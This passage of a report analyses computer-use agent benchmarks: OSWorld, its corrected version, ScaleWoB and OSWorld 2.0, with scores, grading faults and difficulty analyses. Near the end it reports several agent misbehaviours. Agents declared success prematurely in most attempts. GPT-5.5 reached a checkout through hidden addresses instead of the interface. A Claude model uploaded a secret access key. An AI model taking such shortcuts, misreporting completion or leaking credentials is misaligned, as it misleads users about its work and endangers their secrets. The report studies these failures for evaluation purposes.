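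Carlini specified parts of the compiler's design but wrote none of its code. He spent most of his effort on the environment the agents worked in. He collected existing test suites and wrote scripts that tested the compiler on real projects. He kept the test output to a few lines so it wouldn't crowd out other information, and had agents run a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests when they needed a quick answer. After agents began breaking each other's work, he added automatic checks on every change.

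The browser came from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Willison (2026) describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how planning agents created tasks, hundreds of worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether the project was finished. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. According to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, they ran for a week without human intervention, and Cursor's chief executive said the result "kind of works".

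Willison tried the browser himself and reported that Google's home page looked mostly correct, but that the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus icon floated near one of them (reprinted in Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). The browser was much less finished than the compiler. A few days later, Willison (2026) predicted that a small team with AI assistance would build a browser fit for everyday use by 2029.

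### Whether specifications and tests made the long work possible

Both projects imitated software whose correct behaviour other people had already defined in detail. Before Cursor's experiment, Willison had called the public conformance suites that test browsers against web standards the "cheat code" for building a browser. If he is right, agents can work for weeks because they can use detailed specifications and thousands of tests to work out what to do next, and they would do much worse on software that nobody has specified.

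An episode in the compiler project supports this. While the agents worked through test suites, each could pick a different failing test. Compiling Linux, however, was in effect one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so they made no more progress than a single agent. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to involve that remainder, and further rounds narrowed it down. Each agent could now work on a different bug. The model and the goal had stayed the same, so the better feedback probably explains most of the change. The original test was already precise, since Linux either started or didn't, but it didn't show where the fault was.

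But good tests were not enough on their own. When Carlini gave the same project to earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The agents also never met the 32-kilobyte limit, although it was unambiguous. GSO's performance tests are precise too, yet 2025 models nearly always fell short of the expert.

ProgramBench offers a closer comparison, because it includes Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler. The model could check any behaviour against the original program, yet it completed none of the 200 tasks. It spent about 11 dollars on each task, less than a thousandth of the compiler's budget, and had to write its own tests. Running the compiler project again with the same budget but without the ready-made test suites would show how much the suites contributed, but Carlini didn't do this.

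More recent work suggests that agents can now build sizeable software from looser instructions. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) tested nine models on 17 web products modelled on popular software. The agents received 241 feature requests in succession, and a separate agent then tested each finished product in a browser, following 544 test plans in total. The three strongest models passed up to 98 percent of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 percent of attempts. The models may know from training how such products should behave, which would make the requests less vague than they look. But across three releases of one model family, the share of attempts that produced a fully working product rose from 3 to 53 percent on the public products, and better specifications can't explain that gain.

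## Short tasks on a desktop screen: OSWorld

The coding agents described so far type commands and read text. But most office software is designed for people with a mouse, and many of its functions have no command that an agent could type. In *OSWorld* (2024), Xie, Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents can use programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP on a real Linux desktop.

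### From a screenshot to a click

At each step, the agent receives a screenshot. It may also receive the accessibility tree, a text description of the interface that lists buttons, menus and text fields with their names, positions and sizes. The agent responds with mouse and keyboard actions, written as short Python commands. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top, and `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')` copies the selected text. The agent can also wait, or declare the task finished or impossible.

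Grounding means matching an instruction to a place on the screen. An agent that has decided to click "Save" still has to find the button, and a good plan fails if the click lands on the icon next to it. Resizing the screenshot can also cause errors. If the scaffold shrinks a screenshot from 1,920 to 1,280 pixels wide, a button at (1500, 900) on the screen appears at (1000, 600) in the picture. The agent will miss it unless the model or the scaffold multiplies both numbers by 1.5. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the model each window at its original resolution.

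The accessibility tree makes grounding easier because it contains the coordinates as text. In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4V completed 5.3 percent of the tasks with screenshots alone and 12.2 percent when it also received the tree. But Gemini-Pro-1.5 did slightly worse with the tree, and some programs support it poorly. The leading agents of 2026 work without it.

### Zooming out of a spreadsheet

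Before the agent starts one OSWorld task, the benchmark's software launches a virtual machine (a simulated computer) from a saved state and opens a spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc at 260 percent zoom. The user complains that they can't click on the right cell because the cells are too big, and asks the agent to zoom out a little.

The agent could find the zoom slider at the bottom of the window, click to the left of its handle and look at the next screenshot. If the zoom is now 200 percent, the agent can declare the task finished. The agent needs to plan one or two steps ahead, and it gets immediate feedback because the cells visibly shrink.

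The grader inspects the machine's final state. Each task has its own combination of functions that collect evidence, such as a saved file or the browser's cookies, and functions that check it. In this task, the script checks only that the zoom level has gone down. Epoch AI found that a click in the wrong part of the slider can zoom out to an impractical 10 percent, which still passes. A stricter script would have to define "a little" and could reject reasonable solutions.

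### From 12 percent to more than 90

OSWorld has 369 tasks, 101 of which involve more than one program. According to the benchmark's website, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, researchers may leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, so many scores cover only 361 tasks. Thirty tasks are impossible, usually because the user wants something the program can't do, and the agent passes these tasks by saying they can't be done. An agent that called every task impossible would score about 8 percent.

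Xie and colleagues had computer science students try every task. The students knew basic software but had not seen the tasks before. They completed 72.4 percent, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. The best agent at launch in April 2024, GPT-4 with the accessibility tree, completed 12.2 percent. The students completed 71 to 75 percent of the tasks in every category, while GPT-4 completed 27 percent of those in GIMP and the code editor VS Code but only 4 percent of those in LibreOffice.

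By 2026, the best agents scored well above the students on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark from July 2025. *OSWorld 2.0* reports a score of 83.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Vellum, a software company, quotes Anthropic's figures of 83.4 percent for the same model, 78.7 for GPT-5.5 and 76.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows other results from the past year or so. All but the first come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings. "Code actions" means the scaffold lets the model run code directly as well as use the mouse and keyboard.

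| Agent | Date | Code actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Huawei's openJiuwen scaffold | November 2026 | yes | 93.5 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | yes | 90.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | no | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | no | 83.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | no | 80.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | no | 62.9 |

These scores don't show that agents are better than skilled users, because the students were new to some of the software and worked on the original, uncorrected tasks. The gain since 2024 has several causes, including a higher step limit. The first agents had at most 15 steps per task, while the agents in the table had 100. The limit affects newer models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 42.9 percent with 15 steps, 58.1 percent with 50 and 62.9 percent with 100.

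Most OSWorld tasks are short. Epoch AI cites an analysis by Abhyankar and colleagues, who counted the minimum number of clicks, text entries and keyboard commands each task requires. The median was six, and only 5 percent required more than 50. A typical six-action task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. One of the longest tasks, which is to grade multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet, requires 104 actions.

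### Tasks that barely need a mouse

Epoch AI also found that about 15 percent of the benchmark's tasks need only a terminal, the window for typing commands, and no graphical interface. One such task is to install a VS Code extension from a file, which takes a single command. One researcher classified every task, and a second checked a random sample.

In another 30 percent of tasks, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. In one task, for example, the agent must fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. A person would probably do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can identify the open file and change it with a few lines of Python. The grader accepts either method. Agents sometimes use scripts even when the scaffold has no tool for running code. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing Python packages for spreadsheets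 in such a scaffold.

An agent could therefore score up to about 45 percent with little skill at using a mouse, which made the scores of 2025 very hard to interpret. The best agent that August, CoACT-1, could run code and scored 60.8 percent. If it solved all the scriptable tasks, it solved only about 29 percent of the rest. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5 percent, solved about 70 percent of the rest. The leading models must therefore complete many of the more graphical tasks, but a difference of a few points between two of them could still come entirely from scripting.

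Huawei's result shows how hard it is to separate these skills. Yu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in their own scaffold and scored 10 points higher than Anthropic's entry with the same model. They attribute the gap to the scaffold, which examines the files and programs before the first action, keeps track of unsaved work and returns a new picture of the window after each input. But the scaffold also lets the model run typed commands directly in a shell, and these don't count towards the limit of 100 actions. They removed three groups of features in turn but never the shell, so some of the gain may have come from replacing clicks with code.

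The results by application are consistent with this but don't prove it. The new scaffold raised the score on operating-system tasks from 79 to 100 percent, while the score on Chrome tasks stayed at 80 percent. An agent can do many operating-system tasks with commands, but it can't make a shopping website show the right page by changing a file.

### Faulty tasks before and after the corrections

The corrected version fixed about 300 problems that AI companies and other users had reported. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the work took a team of about ten people roughly two months. The problems fell into four main groups:

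- **Changed or blocked websites.** Some sites had new layouts that broke the grading scripts, and others demanded proof that the visitor was human. The team updated the scripts, routed some traffic through other servers and replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with Ticketek.
- **Graders that rejected good work.** One user wants double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The blank line between them can reasonably stay as it is, so the new script accepts both versions.
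- **Unclear or wrongly labelled tasks.** The designers had marked a change to the VS Code background as impossible because they hadn't thought of installing an extension. The team also added file formats, exact paths and other missing details to some instructions.
- **Failed setups.** One task requires the cursor to be on the ninth line of a document. The setup software pressed the down key eight times, sometimes before the document had finished loading, so the cursor ended up in the wrong place.

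XLANG Lab mostly changed the grading scripts and edited instructions only where necessary, but Epoch AI reports that the update affected most instructions and that about another 10 percent have changed since. Either way, the repairs may explain some of the rise in scores, as with Terminal-Bench.

After the update, about 10 percent of the tasks in the version Epoch AI audited still had serious errors. In one, the agent has to calculate a price from a table, and the reference answer is 24.93 although the correct result appears to be 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script also requires both times to be noon.

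About another 10 percent of the tasks depend on live websites. The script for a New York hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign could make the task unsolvable. Such changes may help explain why Chrome tasks account for 39 percent of the points Huawei's agent lost but only 13 percent of all tasks.

Epoch AI did not count ambiguous tasks, because its two reviewers often disagreed about which ones were too unclear. In one task, the user asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes are grouped. Epoch AI argues that ambiguity affects at most 28 percent of the tasks, since the students completed 72 percent. But the students may have guessed correctly on some ambiguous tasks, so that limit applies only to tasks where ambiguity caused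 a failure.

Strong agents still fail when they understand a request differently from the task's designer. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 had to convert uppercase text to lowercase. It had no trouble using the program, but it converted only the passages written entirely in capitals, while the reference document has every letter in lowercase.

Huawei's agent scored 93.5 percent, higher than the roughly 90 percent that might be expected of a perfect agent when about a tenth of the tasks are seriously faulty. This may be because XLANG Lab has repaired some of the faults since the audit, and because others make a task easier, as in the zoom example. Scores this high make it hard to tell the best agents apart.

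### Longer jobs and finer movements

Newer benchmarks have longer tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) average 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones, whereas most OSWorld tasks have a single subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7 percent on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4 percent on OSWorld. This modest drop may not be due to length alone, because OSWorld-Pro also involves more programs per task and less common versions of Linux.

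Phone agents show a larger drop. In *ScaleWoB*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build web pages that imitate 63 phone apps, then tested five phone agents on 120 tasks. The phone agents saw only screenshots and had at most 100 steps. They completed 27.9 percent of all tasks on average and 17.8 percent of the long ones, while people completed 92.1 percent of all tasks. These averages somewhat understate the agents' performance, because two of the five did not run the 46 tasks that require a structured answer, and the published figures appear to count those as failures. The other three averaged about 37 percent over all tasks.

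In an example from Liu and colleagues, success fell from 56.5 percent on simple tasks to 29.1 percent on long ones. Simple tasks, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, took about 15 steps on average, and long tasks about 25. If the risk of failure per step had stayed the same, success on long tasks would have been about 39 percent, so the extra steps probably explain only part of the drop.

Memory may explain some of the rest. In one long task, the agent has to look at the first 15 recommended images and report each one's title, author and the author's follower count. In another, an agent had to add up the fees and taxes from several past trips. It opened every invoice correctly but didn't record the amounts before moving on, and its total was wrong. The agent knew how to use the app, but by the end it no longer had access to the earlier screens.

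Some tasks are also hard for agents because of the movements they require. Liu and colleagues selected 11 tasks that involve moving a slider to a given position, setting a date on a scrolling picker, dragging a control to confirm a payment or holding a finger on an item to open a menu. People completed all 11, Gemini 3 Pro completed five, and the other agents averaged between 0.5 and 1.5.

A drag requires more precise grounding than a click. A click can land anywhere on a button, but a slider has to stop at the right value, so an error of a few pixels can make the task fail. The agents also often didn't know how a control worked, since some scrollbars respond to a tap and others only to a drag. Repeated attempts could reveal this, but the agents rarely changed their approach effectively.

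The simulated apps seem to be a reasonable substitute for real ones. When Liu and colleagues tested the agents on 20 similar tasks in 17 real apps, they ranked in the same order as in the simulated ones. All five agents had scored between 64 and 72 percent on AndroidWorld, an older phone benchmark, so their low scores on ScaleWoB don't mean they lacked basic skills. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may control sliders much better.

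## Desktop workflows that take people hours: OSWorld 2.0

A typical task in the original OSWorld takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released *OSWorld 2.0*, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The tasks include submitting an expense claim, rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing and recreating an edited video from raw clips.

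### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and given a talk at Stanford. The agent has to claim back the registration fee, flights and hotels. The employer's travel guidelines are open on the desktop, and the browser has tabs for an email account, a bank and the claims system. One agent's attempt took 493 steps, including these:

| Step | Program | What the agent did |
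|---|---|---|
| 9 | Word processor | Read the guidelines, which give an account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare |
| 10 | Email | Opened the inbox, which holds the registration receipt, flight tickets and hotel receipts |
| 102 | Email | Read the receipt for four nights in Menlo Park |
| 139 | Claims system | Opened an earlier claim to find the employee number and cost centre |
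| 249 | Bank | Filtered the charges by "Travel" and compared four amounts with the emails |
| 274 | Terminal | Ran a Python script that put pictures of the evidence into three documents |
| 290 | Claims system | Filled in the first page of the new claim |
| 492 | Claims system | Submitted the claim with five expense lines and the three documents |

The Menlo Park receipt lists $1,846.00 for the nights, a $260.61 service fee, $247.38 in taxes and a total of $2,353.99. The agent has to pick the total and find the same amount among the bank charges. The user's instruction doesn't include personal details but refers the agent to the earlier claim for them.

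The task also tests whether the agent will change its plan. A new email can arrive mid-task and change what the claim must contain, so the agent has to recheck its earlier entries. If the evidence is incomplete or inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting. It should also review the whole form, because a submitted claim can still contain errors.

Few of these steps are hard on their own. The task is hard because the agent reads the account codes in step 9 and needs them almost 300 steps later, after working in several other programs. This attempt earned a partial score of 76 percent. The agent submitted the claim but used the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some pictures out of the attachments.

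### Building and grading the tasks

Changes to live websites caused many of the faults in the original OSWorld, so XLANG Lab built 31 websites for OSWorld 2.0. They imitate services such as Gmail, Slack and online banks, mostly under invented names so that agents don't confuse them with the real ones. Every attempt at a task starts from the same accounts, messages and files. The software can also deliver an email or chat message partway through an attempt.

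Some tasks include a simulated user, a language model that plays the person who gave the instruction. It answers the agent's questions using only facts the designers supplied for that task. An agent therefore gets missing information only if it notices the gap and asks.

A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90 percent of the tasks. They learned each field from video tutorials, official documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good task ideas but took too much time, and ideas from a language model often combined unrelated operations or used unrealistic files. The tasks imitate professional work, but in many cases their designers had only studied the profession, not worked in it.

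The grader checks the final state of the computer and the websites against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, which the agent can meet in any order. Programs check most of them. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and these answers account for 11.5 percent of the total score.

Two annotators also worked through each task in full, and several agents attempted it to expose gaps in the grading. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route, a grader that checks only the stops would accept a driving route.

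### Results in June 2026

All the agents worked from screenshots and had a limit of 500 steps per task. Some could send several tool calls in one step, such as a click followed by typed text, while others could send only one.

| Model | Tool calls per step | Binary completion | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72.40 |
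| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | one | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | one | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $3.80 |

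At these prices, running the best agent on the whole benchmark costs about $7,800. With only 108 tasks, chance alone could move the agent's completion rate by about 8 points in either direction, so its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is uncertain.

Near misses are one reason the two scores differ so much. The expense claim above, for example, counts as 76 percent in one score and as zero in the other. But such cases explain only part of the gap. Completed tasks contribute 20.6 points to Claude Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4 percent of tasks that it didn't complete, so its average score on those was

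$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43\%$$

On average, then, the agent earned less than half of the available credit on the tasks it failed.

The stronger models have similar partial-credit scores, but their completion rates differ more. Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 5 points higher than GPT-5.5 on partial credit but completed more than 1.5 times as many tasks, at almost three times the cost. XLANG Lab's researchers conclude that the Claude model's main advantage is turning partial progress into completed tasks.

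The step limit affects some models more than others. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 4.7, sending one call per step, had a partial score of 20.3 percent with 150 steps, 39.8 percent with 300 and 49.1 percent with 500. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7 percent with 150 steps and 49.5 percent with either of the higher limits. Part of this difference arises because GPT-5.5 packs several calls into one step, so it can make more calls within the same limit.

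### Scores since June

Partial scores have risen quickly. By early September 2026, nine newer agents in Yutori's list had passed June's best score. The table compares some of their scores with the figures in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released that month.

| Model | Yutori's list | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 72.6% |
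| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.3% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | |

These scores come from different versions of the test. OpenAI used an August release and only the tasks that work without internet access. According to OpenAI, Anthropic's own tests of Claude Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading, so its score, the highest in the table, may not be comparable with the others. XLANG Lab's researchers advise comparing results only within one release, because changes to tasks, websites or software can affect scores. Yutori, which sells its own agent, compiled its list partly because the official leaderboard hadn't changed since 25 June.

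GPT-6 Astra is also faster than its predecessor. In OpenAI's simulations it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither Yutori nor OpenAI reports binary completion rates for the newer models. Steel.dev, another site that collects results, ranks agents by partial score on its *OSWorld 2.0* page and lists GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate as unpublished. Epoch AI instead charts binary completion rates, using results from the official leaderboard.

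The missing figure matters because agents with the same partial score can complete very different numbers of tasks. An agent with a partial score of 72.6 percent completes about half of all tasks if it averages 43 percent on the tasks it fails, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, but only about a fifth if it averages 65 percent on those tasks. The newer agents do more of the work, but the published scores don't show how often a user would get a finished result.

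### Success by human time

XLANG Lab's researchers also grouped the tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The table shows the binary completion of four models in the June tests.

| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
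| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four models completed a task in the longest group. But the groups are small, so one task moves a score by 4 to 6 points. GPT-5.5's decline from 24.0 to 16.7 percent across the first three groups is a difference of only two completed tasks. An agent that fails all 17 of the longest tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 16 percent. Length can't be the only obstacle, since even GPT-5.5 failed three quarters of the tasks under 45 minutes.

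The human times are rough too. Two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers took the midpoints $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the two ranges and combined them with a geometric mean:

$$t = \sqrt{m_1 m_2}$$

If one annotator chose one to two hours and the other chose two to five, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes, and the estimate would be 137 minutes. The boundaries in the table look precise, but they come from broad ranges like these. METR's researchers instead timed people while they worked.

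### Ten sources of difficulty

To look beyond length, the researchers tagged each task with one or more of ten sources of difficulty. The last two columns show partial scores on the tasks with each tag.

| Source of difficulty | What the agent has to do | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | Match facts from emails, documents and websites | 46 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
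| Visual-spatial precision | Get positions, shapes or timing exactly right | 45 | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| Implicit-state inference | Find facts that the instruction doesn't state and no obvious source contains | 43 | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| Multi-item state tracking | Keep a large set of rows, records or events consistent | 43 | 50.6 | 52.5 |
| Conflict disambiguation | Decide which of several contradictory sources to trust | 39 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
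| Multimodal editing | Edit or check images, video, audio or 3D objects | 30 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| Tutorial following | Apply a written guide, a video or an earlier example | 22 | 37.5 | 43.2 |
| Dynamic environment | Change the plan when new information arrives | 10 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Streaming interaction | Act on a screen that keeps changing | 6 | 57.8 | 36.1 |
| Proactive interaction | Notice missing or invalid information and ask the user | 6 | 43.1 | 52.0 |

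The expense claim has at least five of these. The agent has to follow the guidelines, combine emails with bank records, find the employee number in an old claim, respond to the new email and ask about inconsistent evidence. Other tasks are long even though they involve only one main program. In one, the agent has to rebuild a metal bracket in the design program FreeCAD from a drawing. One agent took 202 steps to produce a plausible bracket with the wrong cylinder diameter, and scored 35 percent.

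A low score on tasks with a given tag doesn't show that this source of difficulty caused the failures. An agent may fail before it gets to the relevant part, or find a way around it. The researchers therefore examined the attempts of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax M3 and gave each attempt one of three labels for every tag on the task:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it, possibly by a reasonable workaround. In a visa application, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a bank certificate showed 12,000 dollars although the programme cost 18,000. It asked the user for a new certificate before submitting.
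- **Blocked:** the agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to cover every spider in a video of a game with black pixels, it missed one and covered too much of the background elsewhere.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the difficulty, failed for another reason or took a shortcut past it. GPT-5.5 passed a task with Chrome's dinosaur game by adding a script to the page that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so the attempt didn't test whether it could react to a moving screen.

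From this analysis, OSWorld 2.0 concludes that agents are weakest at finding and maintaining hidden state, which it says covers four tags: implicit-state inference, multi-item state tracking, conflict disambiguation and dynamic environment. It also describes these as the lowest-scoring tags, but the two leading models' scores don't support that. Both models averaged between 49 and 50 percent overall and scored within about 4 points of their averages on each of the four tags. They did worse on tutorials. The conclusion about hidden state therefore depends on the labels rather than on the scores.

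Agents struggle with tutorials partly because they can't watch a video. In one task, the agent has to recreate a reference video from three raw clips. It extracts still frames, which show what appears on screen but not how long a transition lasts or how fast a title moves.

Scores on the smallest task groups are weak evidence about individual models. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 9 points on proactive interaction, which the researchers take as a sign that it better knows when to ask. But that group has only six tasks, so the lead equals about half the credit for one task. GPT-5.5's high score on streaming interaction includes the scripted dinosaur game.

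### Tasks that are easy for people

The researchers also asked whether agents struggle with the same tasks as people. They counted a task as easy for people if it took less than 30 minutes and hard if it took more than two hours. For agents, they averaged the partial scores of five models and counted a task as easy if the average was above 70 percent and hard if it was below 30 percent.

| Human difficulty | Tasks | Hard for agents |
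|---|---|---|
| Easy, under 30 minutes | 9 | 44.4% |
| Medium, 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57.4% |
| Hard, over 2 hours | 38 | 76.3% |

Tasks that take people longer were more often hard for agents. But of the tasks that are easy for people, only 11.1 percent were easy for agents, while 44.4 percent were medium and another 44.4 percent were hard.

One example in OSWorld 2.0 is a hotel booking on a travel site. The agent has to select a suite at Le Meurice in Paris, but a pop-up offering $88 off covers part of the page and keeps moving. A person follows it with the mouse and closes it. An agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved. In three successive screenshots from one attempt, it is at the upper right, then the lower left, then the middle right.

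The researchers call this a structural limit of agents that work from separate screenshots, and argue that more reasoning can't overcome it. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 got past the moving pop-up and reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 earned full marks without closing the pop-up in the intended way. It searched the website's code, found hidden addresses that the booking buttons use, and opened the checkout directly.

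The 44.4 percent is also weaker evidence than it looks. The task counts above follow from the published percentages and time groups, and only nine tasks were easy for people. Four of those were hard for agents, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent. The agents' average also includes two much weaker models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.7-Plus. If both scored zero on a task and the other three scored 45 percent, the task would count as hard.

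The agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer. The researchers conclude that the time a task takes people predicts an agent's effort better than it predicts the agent's success, and that the trends METR found for software apply only partly to desktop work. The moving pop-up makes their conclusion plausible, but nine tasks are too few to show how large the difference is.

### Lost constraints, missed updates and unrepaired mistakes

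Agents failed more often because they lost information than because they couldn't click a button or write code, which was rare. The lost information could be a required file format or a naming rule that the user had stated at the start. Some agents kept early findings only in a compressed record of their reasoning and lost details before they produced the final document.

Agents also missed updates. In one task, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders according to rules a manager posted in a team chat. While the agent is working, the manager makes an exception for a camera. Later messages raise the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and change the approved supplier. An agent that read the rules only once would fill in the form using outdated rules.

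The two leading models failed this task in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval that arrived late. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a row it should have left alone. This fits how the models generally worked. GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its effort on code and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between code and the graphical interface. Working directly on files takes fewer steps, but the agent can miss constraints visible only in the program.

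Agents also guessed when they should have asked. In the visa application, weaker agents submitted incomplete forms without requesting the missing financial evidence.

Recovering from errors and repairing earlier work took up less than 7 percent of each model's activity, even though the agents left most tasks unfinished. The researchers had GPT-5.5 assess the attempts, including its own, from reports on them, and people checked the assessments before they were used. According to these assessments, GPT-5.5 stopped or declared success prematurely in 90 of its 108 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 86. In the same assessments, the step or time limit seriously restricted only one of GPT-5.5's attempts, but 26 of Claude Opus 4.7's.

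*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) found a similar pattern in five other benchmarks, where problems with planning, checking and feedback were more common than problems with carrying out actions or finding things on the screen. The scaffold in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* addresses the same weakness by checking the result of every action, though Huawei's team tested it only on the shorter OSWorld tasks.

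Some of the recorded failures may be grading errors. In about 40 percent of attempts by the three strongest models in the behaviour analysis, GPT-5.5 found signs that the environment or the grader had not recorded the agent's work properly. In the visa application, Claude Opus 4.7 handled the missing money correctly but lost points because of how the grader compared values. Qian reviewed 150 attempts marked as failures on other benchmarks and found that 15.3 percent of these verdicts were wrong. The grader had rejected good work in 10.7 percent of the attempts, and the task was broken in 4.7 percent. If OSWorld 2.0's grader rejected good work at the same rate, Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate in June would have been about 29 percent. OSWorld 2.0's actual error rate could be lower, because people and agents tested each task before its release.

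The score can also be too high because it doesn't account for harmful side effects. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to a repository. It met every checkpoint, but it also uploaded a file containing a secret access key. It had seen the key earlier and treated it as an ordinary part of the program. A separate safety check caught the leak, but the attempt still counted as complete.

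## Levels assigned by designers and difficulty estimated from results

OSWorld 2.0 rates a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person. Many other benchmark designers sort tasks into numbered levels before any agent attempts them. These levels are easy to assign and read, but designers base them on different things. Item response theory instead estimates difficulty from agents' results.

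### Four ways to number levels

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 466 questions for general assistants. Answering them often requires searching the web and combining the results. Each question's level depends on how many steps and tools its writers needed to answer it. Level 1 questions generally need at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of either. The counts are only a guide, since a question with fewer than ten steps can be Level 3 if it involves complicated web navigation. The designers report that test results support their levels.

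Other researchers don't always use these definitions. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts, describes GAIA's Level 1 as one or two steps and Level 2 as three to five. Under that description, a four-step question with one tool would move from Level 1 to Level 2.

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its levels on how much of the work the user leaves to the agent, much like the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It has 416 desktop tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three models and a group of people completed.

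| Level | What the agent has to do | Tasks | UI-TARS-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out steps the user spells out | 25 | 48.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 96.0 |
| 2 | Plan the steps under predictable conditions | 234 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 74.8 |
| 3 | Adapt when something unexpected happens | 115 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 65.2 |
| 4 | Coordinate subgoals, often across programs | 42 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 59.5 |
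| 5 | Anticipate what the user needs | none yet | | | | |

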